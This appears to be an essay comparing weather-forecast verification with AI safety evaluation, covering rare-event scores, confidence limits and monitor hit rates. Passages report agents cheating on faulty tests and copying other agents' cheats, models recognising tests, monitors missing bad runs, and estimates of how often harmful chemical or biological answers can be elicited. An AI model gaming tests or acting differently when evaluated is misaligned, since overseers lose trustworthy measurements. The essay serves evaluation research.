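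Explaining the check could be enough to start the cheating. When the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams with an empty record whose instructions left that sentence out. Kalai and colleagues want tests to state their scoring rules so that models stop guessing, but stating a rule can encourage cheating if the check is faulty.

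Penalties for wrong answers wouldn't help here either. The check marks a cheat as correct, so cheating earns full marks however large the penalty, while an agent that reports the faulty test earns nothing. An evaluator can't use any formula to separate cheats from honest work if all they have is the total number of passes. Vaid could tell them apart only because honest code couldn't pass, so every pass had to be a cheat.

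Better detection also has limits if agents can see the cheats it catches. The AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, a hit rate of 99.4%. Yet of the 172 agents that then saw one of those cheats in the record, 59 also cheated. A score for the reviewer would measure how well it recognised cheats, but not how much cheating followed.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the previous code of six neighbours, without labels, and one planted agent in each network cheated in every round. In networks where the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Warnings from honest agents kept the final share to 12%.

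Tornadoes come in outbreaks, so weather forecasters also have to deal with events that aren't independent. But recording one tornado doesn't make the next more likely. An evaluator who tested each of Vaid's agents alone would badly underestimate how often they would cheat in a team.

It is unclear how common such outbreaks are in real use. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and about 80% of the agents ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The cheating also didn't always carry over to a new problem. When a second problem came in the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on it 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules.

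### How far realistic tests restore the weather case

Evaluators can reduce test recognition by making tests hard to tell from real use. In December 2025, Marcus Williams and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed "production evaluations". He and colleagues later developed these into their method of forecasting misbehaviour from continued real conversations.

When GPT-5.2 continued its own old conversations, it classified 5.1% of the resulting conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones. Its Peirce score as a detector of tests was therefore about zero. If the model can't tell tests from real use, recognising a test can't change its behaviour, even if it would act differently when it did recognise one.

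This case was easier than a real forecast, in which a new model continues conversations that an older one began. Li and colleagues found that the model that wrote a conversation affects how much it looks like a test, even after another model has rewritten up to nine of the last messages. The effect may be small between successive models from one company, because the differences they found were mainly between companies. They recommend using conversations from the same family of models.

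Agents are harder to test realistically because their work depends on files, websites and other software that may have changed since the original task. OpenAI uses a language model to simulate the responses of these tools. At first, a judge comparing a simulated run with the real one picked the simulated run as real only 11.6% of the time. Giving the simulator the original run, the matching code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services raised this to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge couldn't tell the two runs apart.

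For Astra the figure was 42.6%, and its reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% of the original ones. OpenAI puts more weight on the 42.6%, because the original tasks came from a mixture of models. Both results suggest that the simulation was good but sometimes recognisable.

Realistic tests have also predicted real behaviour better than hard ones. OpenAI's traditional tests include prompts chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release. The hard prompts predicted the direction of the change in 7 of these cases, and the simulated conversations in 12. Models recognising the hard prompts as tests may not be the main reason for the difference, since those prompts were also an unrepresentative sample.

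Tests can be useful without closely imitating ordinary use. Incidents led OpenAI to pause internal use of a model built for long tasks, and it then wrote new tests based on the failures it had seen. It reports that improving the model's results on these tests also made the model behave more safely in real use.

Forecasting real use also makes proper scores useful again. Williams and colleagues scored their forecasts with a form of the logarithmic score. The evaluators make the forecast, while the model and its users produce the outcome, much as in weather forecasting. But the company decides whether to release the model, and if a bad forecast leads it to hold the model back, nobody can check that forecast.

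A realistic evaluation also has to include other agents. Replaying an agent's old tasks will reveal little about whether it copies other agents' cheating if those tasks contain no accepted cheats. Vaid recommends that evaluations let agents see one another's graded work, and that systems label work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests.

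## Events too rare to appear in the sample

Even a perfectly realistic test can be too small to contain the failures that matter most. If a model does something disastrous once in a million uses, a test of 1,000 uses will almost certainly miss it. Meteorologists have a milder version of this problem because their records contain some extreme storms, but the usual forecast scores become uninformative when the storms are very rare.

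### Scores that fade as the rain gets heavier

*The extreme dependency score* (Stephenson, Casati and colleagues, 2008) analyses 6,266 forecasts of six-hour rainfall at Eskdalemuir, an observatory in Scotland, made by the UK's Met Office between 1998 and 2003. Because the forecasts gave amounts of rain, the researchers could choose the threshold for an event and see how the scores changed as they raised it. More than about 5 mm of rain fell in one six-hour period in ten.

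As the event became rarer, accuracy rose towards 1, while the Peirce score and Gilbert's corrected ratio fell towards 0. The same happened with persistence forecasts, which repeated the previous six hours' rainfall. Stephenson and colleagues call this degeneration, and showed mathematically that it normally happens to these scores, and to the threat and Heidke scores, however good the forecasting system is.

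The table below uses an invented system that warns exactly as often as the event happens, and whose hit rate falls at about the speed they found for the Met Office:

| Base rate | Hit rate | Accuracy | Threat score | Peirce and Heidke scores | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.61 | 92.3% | 0.44 | 0.57 | 35 |
| 1% | 0.38 | 98.8% | 0.23 | 0.37 | 95 |
| 0.1% | 0.23 | 99.85% | 0.13 | 0.23 | 390 |
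| 0.01% | 0.14 | 99.98% | 0.08 | 0.14 | 1,900 |

The last column is the odds ratio, ad/bc, where a is the number of hits, b false alarms, c misses and d correct negatives. As events get rarer, it grows without limit for any system whose hit rate falls more slowly than a guesser's. So the same forecasts can seem to get better or worse as the rain gets heavier, depending on the score. In 2004 Göber and colleagues found this conflict in real rainfall forecasts. They trusted the odds ratio and suggested that heavy rain has clearer warning signs. Stephenson and colleagues point out that the two scores should be expected to diverge anyway.

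Degeneration differs from the fall in a detector's precision when bad cases become less common, because in that case the detector's hit rate stays the same. At Eskdalemuir the event itself changed to heavier rain, which is harder to forecast at the right time and place, so the hit rate fell. Ferro and Stephenson stress that even a score unaffected by the base rate can shrink to zero in this way. A system could in theory keep a steady hit rate for increasingly rare events, but Stephenson and colleagues knew of no weather forecasting system that did.

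A Peirce score of 0.14 is accurate, because the system misses 86% of these events. But when every system scores close to zero, it is hard to tell which is best, and readers may conclude that nobody can forecast extremes at all.

### Measuring how fast the hits disappear

Stephenson and colleagues' solution was to measure how quickly performance declines as the event becomes rarer. Suppose forecasters warn as often as the event happens, and let p be the base rate. A perfect forecaster's warnings are hits, meaning the event occurs as warned, on a share p of all occasions. A guesser's are hits on a share p², because the warning and the event coincide only by luck. If the event becomes ten times rarer, hits become ten times rarer for the perfect forecaster and 100 times rarer for the guesser.

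Real forecasters usually fall somewhere between, with hits on a share pᵏ of occasions, where k is between 1 and 2. Taking logarithms gives k = log(a/n)/log p. The extreme dependency score is 2/k − 1, which puts perfect forecasters at 1 and guessers at 0:

extreme dependency score = 2 log[(a + c)/n] ÷ log(a/n) − 1.

At Eskdalemuir, for thresholds above about 5 mm, the score stayed near 0.65 for the Met Office's forecasts and 0.35 for persistence forecasts. Ferro and Stephenson recalculated the score with small changes and put the Met Office's limit near two-thirds. That corresponds to k = 1.2, so each time the event became ten times rarer, the Met Office's hits became about 16 times rarer, compared with about 30 times for persistence forecasts. The Met Office's hit rate therefore fell by 37% with each tenfold increase in rarity, while a guesser's would have fallen by 90%.

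Stephenson and colleagues offer a physical reason for this skill. Heavy rain often comes from large storms that a weather model can follow, whereas light rain can fall almost at random.

The word "limit" implies more certainty than the data support. The rarest events Ferro and Stephenson plotted had a base rate of 1%, or about 63 events in six years. At that rate, their formula for the standard error gives a margin of about 0.09 either way. This is small enough to distinguish the Met Office forecasts from persistence, but the data don't show how the forecasts perform for rain that falls once in a decade.

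### A perfect score for constant warnings

The extreme dependency score does not count false alarms, so a forecaster who warns every time gets a perfect 1, as the table for the invented hail forecaster showed.

The extreme dependency score also depends on the base rate. In Ferro and Stephenson's invented forecasts, described earlier, the event occurs in 10% of cases in the first period and 30% in the second, while the hit rate and false-alarm rate stay the same. The score falls from 0.59 to 0.34. The symmetric extreme dependency score, which Robin Hogan and two colleagues proposed in 2009, also falls, but only from 0.59 to 0.56.

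Ferro and Stephenson's repair starts by writing the old score in terms of the base rate p and the hit rate H:

(log p − log H) ÷ (log p + log H).

When a forecaster issues as many warnings as there are events and the event is rare, the false-alarm rate F is almost equal to p. Replacing p with F therefore hardly changes the score for very rare events, but it removes the dependence on the base rate and makes false alarms count. Two further terms ensure that the result stays the same if "event" and "non-event" swap places. This gives the symmetric extremal dependence index:

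[log F − log H − log(1 − F) + log(1 − H)] ÷ [log F + log H + log(1 − F) + log(1 − H)].

For the invented forecasts it is 0.71 in both periods.

Like several of the scores discussed earlier, the new index rates guessers equally only in large samples. It is also undefined if any of the four counts is zero, which would be a nuisance in AI evaluation, where a good detector may easily have no misses or no false alarms in a small test.

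Ferro and Stephenson also insist on recalibrating forecasts before calculating these scores for extremes. If 1% of periods had more than a certain amount of rain, the 1% of periods with the highest forecasts should count as warnings, whatever amounts those forecasts gave. Without this step, the score's limit can depend on how the frequency of warnings changes as events get rarer, and the score may degenerate. The raw Eskdalemuir forecasts predicted events about 20% too often at low thresholds and about 10% too rarely above 4 mm.

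A recalibrated score, however, describes warnings that nobody issued. It measures how well the forecasting system can distinguish extreme events from other cases, but people have to act on the warnings they receive. Ferro and Stephenson therefore suggest reporting the original bias as well. An evaluator could recalibrate an AI detector that gives each case a suspicion score, but not one that outputs only yes or no.

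*FuXi-Extreme* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) later used the index to compare AI weather models, because the threat score tends to zero for extreme events. The researchers' existing model, FuXi, beat the European weather centre's physics-based forecasts on the most extreme 10% and 5% of conditions, roughly matched them on the top 2%, and did worse on the top 0.5%. Machine-learning forecasts tend to be too smooth, so they added a second model to restore fine detail, and the combination scored best overall.

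A score that was zero for every system would have hidden this reversal. But Zhong and colleagues took their thresholds from past weather data. If they applied the same thresholds to the forecasts without recalibrating, part of the improved model's lead may come from forecasting extremes more often.

### No failures in 1,000 trials

All these scores need at least a few events, and a safety test may have none. Suppose a model completes 1,000 test runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − r)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about e^(−1000r). This chance drops to 5% when r is about 3/1,000. More generally, if n independent trials produce no failures, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

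If a system completes 1,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

Even these limits assume that the trials resemble real use, that the grader catches every failure, and that the trials are independent. A grader that catches only half of the failures doubles the limit to 0.6%. If an evaluator runs 100 prompts ten times each, and failures depend mainly on the prompt, the limit is closer to 3/100 than to 3/1,000.

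Williams and colleagues set such a limit for OpenAI's simulated conversations by preregistering the hypothesis that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT at a rate of about 0.003% or more. By the rule of three, ruling out that rate takes 100,000 conversations without a single instance of the behaviour. A behaviour just below the threshold would still occur about 300 times in ten million conversations.

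Standard error bars are misleading when a test records no failures. The usual formula for the standard error of a failure rate r̂ measured on n trials is √[r̂(1 − r̂)/n], which is zero if r̂ is zero. The error bar then has no width, as if the test had proved that the model never fails. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn against using this formula for small tests, because the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies it only when the sample is large.

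Bowyer and colleagues simulated many evaluations of models whose true accuracy was equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%. With 100 questions, 95% intervals from the standard normal-approximation formula contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The shortfall is much larger for rare failures. If a model fails on average once in 1,000 uses, a test of 1,000 uses will show no failures 37% of the time. The formula then gives an interval from zero to zero, which excludes the true rate, so its "95%" intervals contain the true rate only about 63% of the time.

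Two recommended alternatives are just as easy to calculate. The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, gives an upper limit of 0.38% after 1,000 trials without a failure. A Bayesian interval that treats all failure rates as equally likely before the trials gives a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.3%, which matches the rule of three. The Wilson limit is a little higher because it comes from a two-sided interval.

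### Nearly always right

Tests of ability have a similar problem when accuracy is close to 100%. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions meant to be easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

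The five best models got between 96% and 98% right on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 out of 16. The five models averaged 86% on this measure, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five got at least one of the 16 right in every family, a score of 100%. The usual error bar for a score of 100% has no width, so the researchers used a Wilson interval, which runs from 97.3% to 100%.

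Models with similar ordinary accuracy differ more when they are scored on consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure, which requires consistency. Much of the wider gap comes from compounding over repeated tries. The margins of error also grow, from about 1.5 points to between 4 and 6 for the leading models.

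The results also show that repeated trials are not independent. If Astra's errors fell at random, its single-try accuracy of 97.8% would produce 16 correct answers in a row only 70% of the time. Astra got all 16 right 92.4% of the time because its errors were concentrated on a few questions. But failing one question was a weak sign that a model would fail close variants of it, so running the same prompt again is a poor substitute for trying a slightly different one.

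Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, so these error rates don't apply to easy questions in general. Four people also answered the original question in each family, and 91% of their answers were right.

### Forecasting failures from near misses

The rule of three uses only the fact that no failures occurred. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, learn more from a test without failures by measuring how close each query came to causing one. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a query that the model refuses in the test might still produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. The paper calls this chance the query's elicitation probability.

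The method converts each query's elicitation probability P into a score, −log(−log P), and keeps only the ten highest scores in the test, which belong to the most dangerous queries. It then fits a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of how rare such a query is, and extends the line to larger numbers of queries.

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore shrinks −log P for the worst query by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a 1 in 10⁶ chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁴ chance. In base 10, −log P has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps falling by a third, it will be 2.67 for 10,000 queries, and the worst query would produce the behaviour about once in 460 attempts. For 100,000 queries it will be 1.78, or about once in 60 attempts. An evaluator who tried each of the first 1,000 queries once would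 probably not have seen the behaviour at all.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values follows one of three types of distribution. One of them, the Gumbel, implies a straight line here. The researchers expect a Gumbel by analogy with the way language models improve predictably as training increases, so the main evidence for it is how well it fits.

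To test the method, they had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast results for larger sets. In most of the experiments the "failure" was one particular harmful sentence, because its probability is cheap to calculate. The baseline was a log-normal curve, which they fitted to all the test queries and not just the worst ones:

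| | Extreme-value method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average error for the worst query's probability | 47-fold | 235-fold |
| Average error for the share of queries above a danger threshold | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Average error for the chance of at least one failure | 19-fold | 330-fold |
| How often it underestimated the worst query | 34% | 72% |

The extreme-value method is clearly better and errs more often on the side of caution, but a 47-fold error is still large. The forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these errors were small in absolute terms.

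The forecasts were much more accurate in a smaller, more realistic experiment, in which the researchers sampled real replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing key information. The average error for the worst query was only about 1.5-fold. The method also did well on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. It forecast the worst result among many sets of instructions to the model with an average error of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline.

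The largest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many queries as the tests they were based on. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to billions of queries, but they couldn't check this because generating the queries would cost too much. They also acknowledge that the forecasts have no error bars, depend heavily on which ten queries happen to be worst, and assume that real queries come from the same source as the test queries.

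### Measuring very small probabilities

The method needs accurate elicitation probabilities, and measuring them by asking the same question thousands of times takes a lot of computing. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) did this for 313 harmful requests in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely reply, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. After 10,000 replies to each request, 74% had got at least one. The figures for Qwen2.5-7B were 1.6% and 64%, so a test with one reply per request would have missed a difference between the two models.

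Some of that 74% may come from errors by the judge, which was itself a language model. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, 63% of requests would get at least one flag even if the model being tested never gave a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes, and the share of requests with at least one flag is unusually sensitive to those mistakes.

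Angell and colleagues needed fewer samples because they used importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They drew replies from an altered model that gives harmful answers more often, then weighted each reply by how much more or less likely it was under the original model. This let them estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from only 500 replies. They found that harmless-looking changes in wording could raise or lower the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so no single wording is a good guide to the risk. However, the estimates for 30% of a large set of reworded requests were good predictors of the worst cases among the other 70%.

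Importance sampling works only if the altered model fails in the same ways as the original. According to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), if the altered model rarely produces a kind of failure that contributes much of the original's risk, the few examples that turn up get enormous weights, and the estimate becomes erratic or collapses. This can happen even when the sample contains many failures.

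*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare event in stages, which avoids the need for an altered model. If one prompt in ten produces a fairly long reply, and one in ten of those prompts produces a very long one, then 1 prompt in 100 produces a very long reply. Adding stages makes it possible to estimate smaller probabilities without a huge sample at any stage. The researchers estimated how often models produce extremely long or repetitive replies using as few as 200 prompts.

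The researchers drew their prompts from an artificial random process, and their estimates changed substantially when they changed that process. They therefore warn against reading the results as failure rates in real use. The same caution applies to any tail probability, because it depends on both the model and the source of prompts.

### What each field assumes about the tail

Meteorologists and AI researchers both use extreme-value theory to extend a pattern from fairly rare events to rarer ones. In meteorology, the extremal scores describe how closely forecasts and weather agree when both are extreme, while Jones and colleagues extrapolate how dangerous the worst queries to an AI model are. A wrong extrapolation may lead a weather service to prefer the wrong forecasting system, but it could lead an AI company to release a dangerous model.

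Each formula also builds in some assumptions about the far tail. Under the weather model, the hit rate eventually falls to zero unless the limiting score is exactly 1. Under Jones and colleagues' straight line, the worst query's probability eventually climbs towards 100%, which implies that some query will defeat any safeguard almost every time. If a safeguard kept every query's probability below 1%, the line would overestimate the risk. Another of the three distributions in extreme-value theory allows for such a ceiling, and Jones and colleagues suggest testing which distribution fits best.

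Both approaches can fail if the rarest events have different causes from less rare ones. Meteorologists have some protection because they understand the physics of storms. AI researchers have no comparable theory of why some queries succeed, and unlike meteorologists, they face attackers who look for gaps in their forecasts. A new kind of attack could work on the first attempt after 100,000 older ones had failed, and researchers could not have predicted it from those failures.

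Meteorologists also gain more from waiting than AI companies do. Every year adds heavy rain to the Eskdalemuir record, and gauges measure it well. An AI company can also look for failures after release, but when failures are this rare, nearly all of a detector's alarms are likely to be false, and people will have to check the alarms to find out whether the forecast was right.

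## Which cases get counted

In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) use two cases to show that the public mostly judges forecasts after a disaster. If only those occasions count, they write, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy". In the first case, a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public before a 2009 earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. In the second, newspapers celebrated the few economists who had predicted the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008.

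The hit rate has the same weakness when used alone, because a forecaster who always warns scores 100%. Less obviously, the problem also affects proper scores, which are designed to reward honest forecasts.

### How a proper score stops being proper

Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of hail is 2% and will receive a Brier score only if hail falls. If the forecast probability is p, that score will be (1 − p)². Lower scores are better, so the forecaster gets the best score by forecasting 100%.

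The same thing happens with forecasts of amounts. Let S(F, y) be a proper score for a forecast distribution F when the outcome is y, and let w(y) be 1 for outcomes that count and 0 for the rest. A forecaster whose true belief is the density g expects a score of

∫ w(y) g(y) S(F, y) dy.

Apart from a constant, this is the score expected by someone who believes the density is w(y)g(y)/c, where c is the chance that the case will count. Because S is proper, that density is the best forecast. The forecaster therefore does best by forecasting as if the extreme outcome were certain.

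Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes to show how large the effect can be. Each outcome was the sum of a predictable part and an unpredictable part, with the unpredictable part supplying two-thirds of the variance. The perfect forecaster knew the predictable part. The unconditional forecaster knew only how outcomes vary overall. The "extremist" knew as much as the perfect forecaster but always added 2.5 standard deviations. The table gives their average squared errors and their continuous ranked probability scores (CRPS), which add up the Brier scores for exceeding every possible threshold. Lower is better for both:

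| Forecaster | Squared error, all cases | Squared error, highest 5% of outcomes | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | **0.67** | 2.12 | **0.46** | 0.96 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | **1.61** | 2.05 | **0.79** |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the highest 5% of outcomes. This reversal happens only when outcomes are fairly hard to predict. When most of the variation in outcomes is predictable, the perfect forecaster does best on the extreme cases too.

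Lerch and colleagues found a similar reversal in forecasts of the US economy from 1985 to 2011. Of four statistical models, one that let its parameters change over time forecast economic growth best. On the roughly 10% of quarters with the lowest growth, a simpler model with fixed parameters did better. Scoring only the quarters with the highest inflation made all four models look better at forecasting inflation a year ahead than in the current quarter. That is hard to believe, but each comparison had only about 11 quarters left, so chance may have contributed.

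### Weighting the score

Lerch and colleagues recommend keeping every case and changing the weight inside the score. The threshold-weighted CRPS adds up the Brier scores only for thresholds in the range of interest, such as rainfall above 20 mm. *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts* (Allen, Bhend and colleagues, 2022) describes an equivalent method, which replaces every forecast or observed value below 20 mm with 20 mm and then calculates the ordinary CRPS. Dry days still count, so a forecaster who gave a high chance of 30 mm on a dry day gets a worse score.

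In the simulation, this score restored the correct order of the forecasters, with 0.018 for the perfect one, 0.019 for the unconditional one and 0.575 for the extremist. The extremist's score was clearly worse, but the other two were almost the same. Lerch and colleagues found that weighted scores are often no better than ordinary ones at detecting which forecast is better.

They also found a bias in the opposite direction. Weighting removes the incentive to exaggerate, but if no outcome in the sample passes the threshold, the weighted score depends only on how much probability each forecaster put above it, and whoever put the least there gets the best score. In simulations with 100 outcomes and a high threshold, tests tended to favour a forecast that understated the extremes over a more accurate one.

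Forecasts of a single number need a different remedy. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, imagines a weather agency with two systems for forecasting hourly rain. System A is automatic and cheap. System B costs more, and its team sees A's forecasts before issuing its own. The two do equally well overall, but B's team says that B is better at heavy rain. The agency will close B unless it proves this within a year, and considers four rules for choosing which hours to score:

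| Hours that count | How a team could exploit the rule |
|---|---|
| At least 20 mm fell | B's team forecasts the average it would expect if it already knew that at least 20 mm would fall |
| A or B forecast at least 20 mm | B's team raises its forecast to 20 mm whenever it expects 20 mm to beat A's forecast, so that the hour counts |
| A or B forecast at least 20 mm, or at least 20 mm fell | B's team does the same, and otherwise forecasts at least 19.9 mm in case heavy rain makes the hour count |
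| A forecast at least 20 mm | A's team never forecasts more than 19.9 mm, so no hour counts |

Taggart's alternative splits the squared error into a part for low values and a part for high values, and scores every hour. If x is the forecast, y the observed rain and a the threshold, the high part is

(y − a)₊² − (x − a)₊² − 2(y − x)(x − a)₊,

where₊ turns negative numbers into zero. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the average they really expect. With a threshold of 20 mm, forecasting 10 mm when 30 mm falls costs 100 points, and forecasting 30 mm when 10 mm falls costs 300. So this score also has a built-in view of how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, and for errors of this kind it treats the false alarm as three times worse.

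### Can machine-learned models forecast record weather?

These choices recently decided whether machine-learned or physics-based weather models were judged better at forecasting record-breaking events. Machine-learned models now match or beat physics-based ones on many standard measures, but they learned from past weather, so they might fail when the weather breaks records. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, concluded that HRES, the European weather centre's physics-based model, was better on such events. A press release from KIT (2026), a German university, quoted one of the researchers as saying that for the most extreme events "physics-based models remain indispensable".

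Zhang and colleagues had measured errors on the occasions when a record fell. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, with the same Zhang among them, then scored one set of forecasts for 2022 in several ways. These are the results for heat records, with the threat scores calculated from their figures:

| Model | Records missed | Share of record forecasts that were false | Forecasts per record | Threat score |
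|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 47% | 65% | 1.52 | 0.27 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 | 0.16 |

HRES predicted records far more often than the three machine-learned models, so it caught more of them and raised more false alarms. It generally had the lowest squared error when only observed records were counted. On Taggart's score, it did considerably worse than all three at longer ranges, and false alarms made up 86% of its penalty for heat. Biegert and colleagues found that all four models' forecasts contained roughly the same information about extremes, though Pangu-Weather's had the least. The rankings changed mainly because the scores penalize different kinds of miscalibration.

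The machine-learned models forecast fewer records because they were trained to keep their average error small, which makes them predict close to the average of the possible outcomes. Even an ideal forecast of the average falls short in cases chosen because their outcomes were extreme. In Lerch and colleagues' simulation, the perfect forecast averages 0.67 when the outcome is 2 and 1.0 when it is 3, so the shortfall grows from 1.33 to 2. Zhang and colleagues had found that the models' errors were larger when records were broken by wider margins, and took this as a sign that the models couldn't extrapolate. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, point out that the same pattern would appear even if the models could extrapolate.

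Zhang and colleagues' result still matters to anyone who reads one of these single forecasts as a yes-or-no warning, because they would miss more records with the machine-learned models. Biegert and colleagues acknowledge that Taggart's score arguably favours models trained on squared error and may not suit users for whom a miss is the worse mistake.

Newer machine-learned systems issue many forecasts at once, which gives a probability for each event and allows a fairer comparison. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two of these systems with the European centre's set of 50 physics-based forecasts. Three days ahead, the machine-learned systems' Brier scores for record heat were 21% and 24% better than the centre's. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than all the physics-based forecasts, while 9%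 to 21% were hotter than all the forecasts from a machine-learned system.

Van Velthoven and colleagues also found that such systems did better on heat and cold records, and checked where the gains came from. Two days ahead, the threshold-weighted score of one system, WeatherNext 2, was 21% better than that of the physics-based forecasts for heat records, but about 99% of that improvement came from occasions when no record fell. When a record did fall, its ordinary CRPS was 3% worse. For heat far beyond the old record, its weighted score was 61% better, but its CRPS on the events was 18% worse, based on only 28 events.

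Avoiding false alarms is an achievement, especially as the physics-based system predicted those most extreme events about eight times too often. But a single weighted score doesn't distinguish between avoiding false alarms and predicting disasters that happen. Van Velthoven and colleagues' method separates the two by splitting the score into one part for events and another for non-events.

### Known failures and remembered warnings

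AI evaluators often build tests from cases that earlier models got wrong, as Kelly and colleagues did for Humanity's First Exam and OpenAI did for its hard prompts. Suppose two models each fail a random 10% of requests, and an evaluator makes a test from the requests the first model failed. The first model's recorded failure rate on this test is 100% and the second's is about 10%, although the models are equally good. Real models tend to fail some of the same requests, so the gap would usually be smaller.

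Such a test can still compare two later models fairly if neither was used to choose the cases. Evaluators can safely select cases by something known in advance that no competitor can influence. For example, a weather service can limit scoring to forecasts for July, but not to forecasts for days that turned out hot.

Investigators of an AI incident are likely to ask whether any person or monitor gave a warning. Suppose ten monitors each flag a random 20% of runs. The chance that at least one flagged the run that led to the incident is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. An investigator who looked only at that run would probably find a monitor that seemed to have worked. To learn whether it had any skill, the investigator would need to know how many harmless runs it flagged.

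Lerch and colleagues cite a study by Denrell and Fang of economists in a *Wall Street Journal* survey. Economists who were more accurate on extreme outcomes tended to be less accurate overall. A correct prediction of one AI incident is therefore weak evidence of good judgement unless the forecaster's other predictions are also available.

### Events that nobody recorded

Finley had a more basic problem, because he didn't know about every tornado. Murphy notes that the tornado reports were still incomplete when Finley wrote his paper. The effect on his scores depends on where the unrecorded tornadoes were:

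| | Hit rate | Precision | Threat score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley's figures | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| If observers missed half of all tornadoes | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| If they missed half of those without a forecast and none of the others | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.19 |

In the second row, many of Finley's false alarms were really hits, so he was better than he appeared. In the third row he was worse than he appeared, which is a particular risk with modern warnings because people look harder for a tornado where they expected one.

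This problem is extreme when a company reviews only the AI runs that its monitor flags. The reviewers learn the monitor's precision but not its hit rate, because they never see a miss. The earlier detector catches 95 of 100 bad runs in a million and also flags 9,999 harmless ones. Suppose the reviewers read every flagged run, plus 1,000 of the others chosen at random, and find nothing bad among the 1,000. By the rule of three, there could still be about 3,000 misses as far as they know, so the hit rate could be as low as 3%. To show that there were fewer than ten misses, they would have to read about 300,000 unflagged runs and find nothing bad.

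Reviewers can do better by sampling more heavily from runs that the monitor scored just below its threshold, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. But this method won't find many of the bad runs that the monitor rated entirely harmless.

### Errors in the truth

The record sometimes includes events that didn't happen. Suppose one AI run in 1,000 is bad, and labellers recognise every bad run but also wrongly mark one harmless run in 1,000 as bad. About half of the runs labelled bad are then harmless, and a perfect detector would appear to have a hit rate of only about 50%. The same error rate would hardly matter on a test with equal numbers of bad and harmless runs.

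Even temperature records have this problem. Wessel and colleagues compared two standard reconstructions of the weather in 2022. One had 622,799 cases of record heat over land and the other 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. If one reconstruction were a forecast of the other, its threat score would be 0.29, hardly better than the 0.27 for HRES's real forecasts, although the two studies defined records slightly differently. Many of the mismatches were on similar days and in neighbouring places, like the tornadoes just outside Finley's districts that Hazen complained about.

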